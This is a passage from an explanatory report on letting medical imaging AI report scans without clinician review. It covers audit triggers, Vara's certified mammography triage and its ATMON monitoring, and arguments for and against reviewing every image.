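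| The hand-off rate leaves its normal range on one scanner | Accepted answers from that scanner | Radiologists check a sample of its films |
| An accepted answer contributes to serious harm | Answers to that question | The hospital investigates, informs the maker and checks similar cases |

A long queue of handed-off cases is not a reason to switch the model off, because doing so would make the queue longer. To shorten the queue, the hospital needs more readers or fewer non-urgent scans. Switching the model off is much easier in assisted reading, because clinicians lose only its drafts.

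Switching the model off doesn't help patients who already have wrong answers in their records. After confirming a fault, the hospital has to review the answers it accepted since the fault began. Eight weeks at 4,200 accepted answers a week leaves 33,600 films to review, so the hospital should start with films where a missed finding would be most dangerous and with patients it can still treat.

### Vara's certification

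In September 2026, Vara's mammography system received European certification to report clearly normal scans without a radiologist. The system is an image classifier, not a VLM, but it is the closest precedent for a hospital considering whether to accept a model's output without review. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised population screening and excludes women with symptoms and other diagnostic work. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the system doesn't classify as clearly normal. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* adds that use remains subject to national guidelines.

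The certified product includes a monitoring system called ATMON. According to Vara, it tracks each site's operating point, changes in mammography equipment, software health, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading, while other sites can continue using the product to clear mammograms.

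That is a sound design, but its value depends on the limits, and Vara's announcement gives no figures for them. It also doesn't report how often ATMON has returned a site to full reading, or how quickly. Some of ATMON's signals must be slow because each site finds few cancers. The German PRAIM study screened about 460,000 women at 12 sites in 20 months, or about 1,900 women per site each month. At six cancers per 1,000 women, a site would find about 12 a month, and that count would commonly vary between seven and 18 by chance alone. ATMON could detect a new scanner the same day, but it would need many months of data to identify a modest fall in the cancer detection rate.

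Vara is the only source for several other claims, including that it has monitored every case for seven years. The Next Web notes that Vara hasn't named the body that certified it, and that its documents put its share of German screening at anywhere from roughly 50% to more than 60%. PRAIM is independently published evidence, but it didn't test leaving mammograms unread.

Vara also presents ATMON as a way to meet the AI Act's human oversight requirement. That requirement takes effect in August 2028, so the certificate doesn't show that ATMON would meet it.

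### Should a person review every image?

Those who want a clinician to review every image argue that calling a scan normal is itself a medical decision with direct consequences for the patient. Brady and colleagues suspect that such decisions will need human co-supervision for some time. A clinician knows the context and may notice when an answer makes no sense for the patient. A widely used autonomous system can also repeat the same mistake across many hospitals. Brady and colleagues don't rule out autonomy, but they want more evidence and a longer record in practice before each step towards it.

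Those who favour unreviewed acceptance point to radiologists' current workload. Vara points out that European programmes read each mammogram twice although about 97% are normal, and argues that the shortage of radiologists makes this unsustainable. If software reports the clearly normal cases, radiologists can concentrate on the rest. Vara compares its system to an autopilot that handles the stable stretches and hands control back when conditions change. There is also a precedent in eye care, where the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to check retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease with no clinician interpreting the result.

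Much of the disagreement is about how many errors a reviewer would prevent. In the audit example, the hospital accepts 21 wrong answers a week at an error rate of 0.5%. If reviewers would correct half of them, reading all 4,200 films prevents about ten errors, or one per 400 readings. At an error rate of 2%, it prevents one per 100 readings. A hospital willing to do up to 200 readings to prevent one error should therefore accept the answers without review at the 0.5% rate and review them all at the 2% rate. Automation bias weakens the case for review, because reviewers who tend to agree with the model correct fewer of its errors.

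The other dispute is whether monitoring can replace some of the evidence regulators now demand before approval. The FDA is considering this substitution for generative AI. Innolitics supports it, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of the software at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA guidance has allowed similar substitutions for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept them.

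The audit example supports monitoring in addition to testing, but not in place of it, because errors accumulate and affect patients before the alarm. A hospital could reduce that harm by giving the model more independence gradually. Radiologists would at first read every film the model accepted, then a shrinking random sample as its record improved, and every accepted film again after each update.
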